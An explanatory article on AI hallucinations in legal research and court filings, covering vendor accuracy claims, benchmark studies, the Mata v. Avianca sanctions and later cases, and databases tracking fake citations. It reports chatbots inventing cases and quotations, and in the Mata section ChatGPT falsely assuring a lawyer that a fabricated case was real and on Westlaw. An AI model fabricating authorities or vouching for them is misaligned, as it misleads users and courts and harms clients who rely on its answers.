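The publishers had promised greater accuracy than this. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which helped test GPT-4 on the bar exam, claimed its assistant "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext for $650 million, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

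Part of the dispute is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis's claim can be true only if it means that each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be free of hallucinations. After the test, LexisNexis released a new version and said that "our promise is not perfection", only that the linked citations are free of hallucinations.

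The researchers' broader definition seems more useful to lawyers because they can easily catch an invented case by looking it up, but have to read the source to catch a misgrounded citation. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further and proposes judging each important claim by whether the authority supports it for the relevant court, date and stage of the case.

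Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to Westlaw's AI tool three times, so their first results covered only one of the company's products, Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two legal tools.

Few customers could have measured these rates themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the large law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing concrete measurements. Checking the output took so much work that the firm found any efficiency gain hard to measure.

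### Newer models, and a comparison with lawyers

Neither Stanford study tested human lawyers, so neither can show whether the tools did worse than a person would have. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, made that comparison in its 2025 *VLAIR* study of legal research. Large law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers from another firm had two weeks to answer the questions using any resources except generative AI. The graders didn't know which answers came from AI. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

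The lawyers scored 69% overall, while the four AI products, including ChatGPT with web search, scored between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and the AI products scored between 78% and 81%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the three specialized legal products, but the legal products scored six points higher on average for their sources.

This is good evidence that AI with search can match or beat lawyers who work without AI on self-contained research questions, but weaker evidence that AI is better at research in general. Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost marks for missing elements, and got fewer zeros than the AI products. The lawyers also did better on four of the ten question types, mainly those where context and judgment mattered. The test allowed no follow-up questions. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's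 *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor did. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall with newer models. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

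RAG systems show a similar pattern. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested four models with two search methods on questions about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. In the best combination, GPT-5 with keyword search, 20% of the answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code contained at least one unsupported claim. With the other search method, those rates rose to 36% and 22%. The worst system, built on a small Llama model, reached 48%.

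On a separate set of 142 questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4. Between 18% and 34% of its answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 4% to 18% for GPT-4. GPT-5's answers were longer, which gives more room for error, but its error rate per claim was also higher. Das and colleagues say that GPT-5 contradicted the evidence less often. That finding is hard to rely on because, for some systems, they report more answers with a contradicted claim than with any unsupported claim, which is impossible under their definitions.

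In this test, GPT-5 still made at least one unsupported claim in 23% to 39% of its answers to the expert's false-premise questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) acknowledges that models have improved greatly since the first Stanford study, but considers false premises the most worrying risk for people who represent themselves. They often describe their problem based on popular misconceptions about the law, and a model may accept those misconceptions and base its answer on them.

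*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested legal agents, systems in which a model plans its own steps and uses tools such as a statute search before it answers. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro in a standard agent setup, hallucinated at least once in 89% of its runs.

The 89% is the share of runs in which an AI judge found at least one error, not the share of final answers that were wrong. The researchers gave the judge a list of 27 types of error, ranging from inventing a statute to citing the wrong paragraph of a real one or reaching a conclusion too early. The judge examined the whole run, including the intermediate reasoning and the use of tools.

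The questions were also unusually hard. All of them concern Chinese law, and the researchers kept a question with a fixed answer only if six other models had each failed it on all four attempts. Still, the strict count doesn't fully explain the figure, since the same system committed on average more than a quarter of the listed types of legal error in a single run.

On questions with a fixed answer, Zhou and colleagues also looked at just the runs that reached the correct answer. On average across the systems, 68% of those runs contained at least one error about the law or its application to the facts. A lawyer who copied the reasoning into a brief could have put a false statement of law before a judge, even though the conclusion was correct.

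## Mata v. Avianca and the sanctions that followed

Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, turned to ChatGPT in early 2023 because his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. His client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline had asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

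In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) later reconstructed what Schwartz had typed. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his side of the question, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, for "specific holdings" and for more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. He had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

The brief reached the court on March 1, 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The invented cases therefore came from an older model, probably GPT-3.5, which had failed the bar exam. This weakens *Mata* as evidence that a model can pass the exam and still invent cases, but GPT-4 also often misstated case law in the later Stanford tests.

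### From the filing to the fine

Schwartz was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca checked it for flow and grammar but read none of the cases it cited.

On March 15, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. They named seven that they could not find. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew the brief. Schwartz testified that he had assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up."

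Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find several of them. On April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight decisions, which Schwartz had put together. ChatGPT had invented six of the eight, and none of those six was a complete opinion. LoDuca conceded in his affidavit that he could not find the ninth.

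After Castel threatened sanctions, Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT. He attached screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. It answered that the case was real and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Dahl and colleagues later measured the same tendency to say yes. Schwartz first presented the exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had misled him, but in June he said it had confirmed his suspicions. Castel found that these shifting accounts damaged Schwartz's credibility.

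On June 22, Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion.

### What a fabricated case looks like

Schwartz had asked ChatGPT about *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Its docket number, 18-13694, belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, leads to a decision by a different appeals court. The three judges named in it are real, but one of them sits on the Fifth Circuit.

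The text is much less convincing than the heading, and Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese. The plaintiff then becomes Anish Varghese, who complains that the airline overbooked his flight and refused to let him board. He files for one kind of bankruptcy but is later described as being in another, with no explanation. The opinion stops without reaching a conclusion.

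Castel listed six cases cited in *Varghese* that do not exist as cited. One was *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, the ninth decision that LoDuca could not find. A real Supreme Court case has that name, but it has a different citation and does not discuss the bankruptcy question. Six more citations in *Varghese* lead to real decisions, including one about sanctioning lawyers under Rule 11, that lack the quoted words or don't support the point.

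So this document contains both fabricated citations and what the Stanford researchers call misgrounded ones. Anyone who looked up the citation would have found the wrong case, and Castel thought that reading the opening passages would have exposed the rest. But when Schwartz wrote the brief, he had only ChatGPT's summaries and excerpts.

Fake cases now appear in legal databases too, because judges have to name them when discussing them in decisions. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Lexis is introducing a notice at the top of these decisions to warn readers about "unverifiable citations".

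### Rule 11 and bad faith

Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about getting help from a reliable AI tool, and he mentioned junior lawyers and legal databases as other ordinary sources of help. But under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel held that a fake opinion is not "existing law" and provides no basis for changing the law.

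A lawyer does not violate Rule 11 just by being wrong about the law. Castel also had to find subjective bad faith, which is more than carelessness, because he had raised the question of sanctions himself. When an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. When a judge acts alone, the lawyer gets no such grace period, and precedent in New York's federal courts requires the finding of bad faith. Bad faith can include "conscious avoidance", which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it.

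Schwartz's bad faith came after the first filing. He had searched for *Varghese* without finding it, and he understood that the judge also couldn't find the cases. He still prepared the April affidavit without mentioning either fact. Castel wrote that poor research alone would have been merely unreasonable.

Castel was stricter with LoDuca, finding that he had already acted in bad faith when he signed the March brief without checking anything. LoDuca then swore to an affidavit whose contents he knew nothing about, and he lied about his vacation. Still, Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had come clean in March or April.

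The penalty was small because Rule 11 allows only what is needed to deter a repetition. Castel believed the lawyers were sorry, and he took into account the bad publicity they had already received. Avianca had not asked them to pay its legal costs.

### Penalties since 2023

Judges have continued to treat a cover-up as worse than the original mistake. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit considered a reply brief that a lawyer had written largely or entirely with AI. According to Andrew Gould's *Fifth Circuit Explains How (Not) to Use AI in Briefing*, she had not verified the brief's quotations and citations and gave the court misleading explanations. The court fined her $2,500. According to Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, the court said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit made a similar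 remark when it fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case of November 2026 in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, the local lawyer on the case, was in a similar position to LoDuca. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but unlike LoDuca, he took responsibility for its errors.

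Deleting a fake citation may not be enough. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers removed the invented cases but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. The judge called this a cover-up. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Markus Brinsa describes a lawyer who misquoted real decisions and then corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks, which left the cases inaccurately described. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

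In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla imposed what may be the most extreme sanction so far, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a case in the same New York court as *Mata*. Steven Feldman, one defendant's lawyer, had filed a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant noticed and gave him a chance to withdraw it. Feldman instead asked that lawyer to check his new draft.

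Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his response, Feldman compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the ancient library of Ashurbanipal. He also included another false quotation, attributing to *Mata* words that came from a law firm's article about the case. A few weeks later, he filed a brief that cited another nonexistent decision. He said he had put his citations through three rounds of AI review instead of reading the cases.

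Failla wrote that she objected to Feldman's refusal to verify his work and to be honest about it, not to AI "per se." Before ending a case as a sanction, she had to weigh the lawyer's bad faith, the harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether he had corrected the errors and whether he was likely to repeat them. All five factors went against Feldman, and she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on the merits of its defense. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, says the client's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

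In October, evidently in the same case, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed him, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Many of the largest sums are legal fees. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* explains that opposing lawyers have realized they can ask to be paid for time spent contesting a filing that cites fake cases. In one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500.

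Lawyers can also lose their licenses. On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal judge told her to produce the cases, she submitted 1,395 pages of other decisions. She did not admit using AI until the judge questioned her at a hearing. He fined her $7,500.

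That suspension is a poor measure of how courts punish fake citations, however, because Wilson had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts. She owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including $625,000 from a malpractice suit over a roofing dispute. *People v. Crabill* is a better comparison. In November 2023, five months after *Mata*, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. He had discovered that his citations were fake, told nobody and then blamed an intern.

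The largest penalties have grown, but the typical one has not. Vaquill AI found dollar figures for 158 of the main public database's American cases involving lawyers. The highest was $110,204, in *Couvrette*, but the median was $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay. Some courts impose no penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes one that only reminded a lawyer that anyone who uses AI must "scrupulously review its work product".

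### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started that database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). By late November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries.

*AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, in a decision that someone had relied on material an AI invented. An opponent's accusation is not enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and calls this a judgment call. He doesn't try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court.

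Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries on October 12, 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and about 20 involved others, including expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, so the total is not a count of sanctioned lawyers.

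The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Since then the number of cases has started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23.

The latest figures make the decline look larger than it is, because Charlotin is still adding older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November. At most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older. Courts also take months to respond to a filing. The Delaware lawyers, for example, were penalized in November 2026 for a brief from the year before.

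### Why the count is not an error rate

An error rate for AI in court would be:

error rate = AI-assisted filings with fabricated material / all AI-assisted filings

Nobody knows how many filings were written with AI or how many of those contain hallucinations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by a company that sells software to law firms, divides about 955 American cases from the database into roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. But the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 leave out hallucinations that nobody caught. If people had used AI to write filings in one case out of twenty, the same count would give a rate twenty times as high, even without the undetected errors.

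Detection is also improving. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Patty Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, discusses automated checks for courts. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. Lawyers have another reason to check, because courts have admonished some for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings, according to a June 2026 ABA Journal article quoted on Kip Currier's ethics blog. When opponents and judges use such tools, the count of detected errors rises even if the number of errors stays the same, but it falls when lawyers use them before filing.

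The database can't show which model is most reliable either. Vaquill AI found that the tool was listed as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American lawyer cases, and named in only 117. About 57 of those 117 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, which may just reflect how many people use it. Between 30 and 40 named a product sold to lawyers, such as Casetext's assistant, CoCounsel.

In some cases it is unclear whether AI was responsible. On December 4, 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court considered a brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write that section of the brief. The court struck the citations and referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding where they came from, since lawyers have to verify their citations either way. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out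 that a different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case as an AI incident.

British counts differ for similar reasons. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases affected by AI problems in 2026. That count includes a case unrelated to citations, in which a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a transcript into a tear-jerking victim statement.

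### Whether to blame lawyers or their tools

Courts almost always blame the lawyer. After counsel in *Farris*, an April 2026 case, admitted using CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Clio, which has a commercial interest in lawyers using AI, argues that lawyers need to follow the existing rules and that no new ones are needed. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in ABA Journal's *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem* (2024), says that AI also mischaracterizes precedents and omits context, so someone has to check its output anyway.

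Others put more of the blame on the tools. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that the way people use chatbots still encourages them to assume that a polished answer is correct. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, worries mainly about people who can't afford a lawyer. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, she calls it a scandal that AI tools have "betrayed" so many of them. She is much less forgiving of lawyers, and told Bloomberg that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get their attention.

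Her distinction seems right. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, and Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites for doing so. The software is even harder to blame when a lawyer cites fake cases again after a warning. Scientific American describes a lawyer in Alabama who promised the state's supreme court that he would not cite a made-up case again, and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

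Rule 11 also applies to people without a lawyer, but it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances. Someone who has never read a court decision may not know that a chatbot can invent one. Even if they look up a case the chatbot cited, they may not be able to tell whether it supports their argument.

Lawyers also have a somewhat better excuse when the case is real but the quotation is false. Clay Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) criticizes lawyers who take shortcuts but adds that AI tools produce false claims and quotations that are hard to detect. Lawyers still have a duty to check for these errors, but the extra work makes busy lawyers more likely to neglect it.

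Charlotin, who has probably read more of these cases than anyone, considers hallucination mostly a technical issue and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He attributes this year's decline largely to better models and tools. If he is right, the tools were an important cause of the problem even when the lawyers deserved to be punished. But fear of sanctions may also have contributed to the decline. His data leave out filings without fake citations, so they can't show how often the model got the citations right and how often a lawyer removed the wrong ones.
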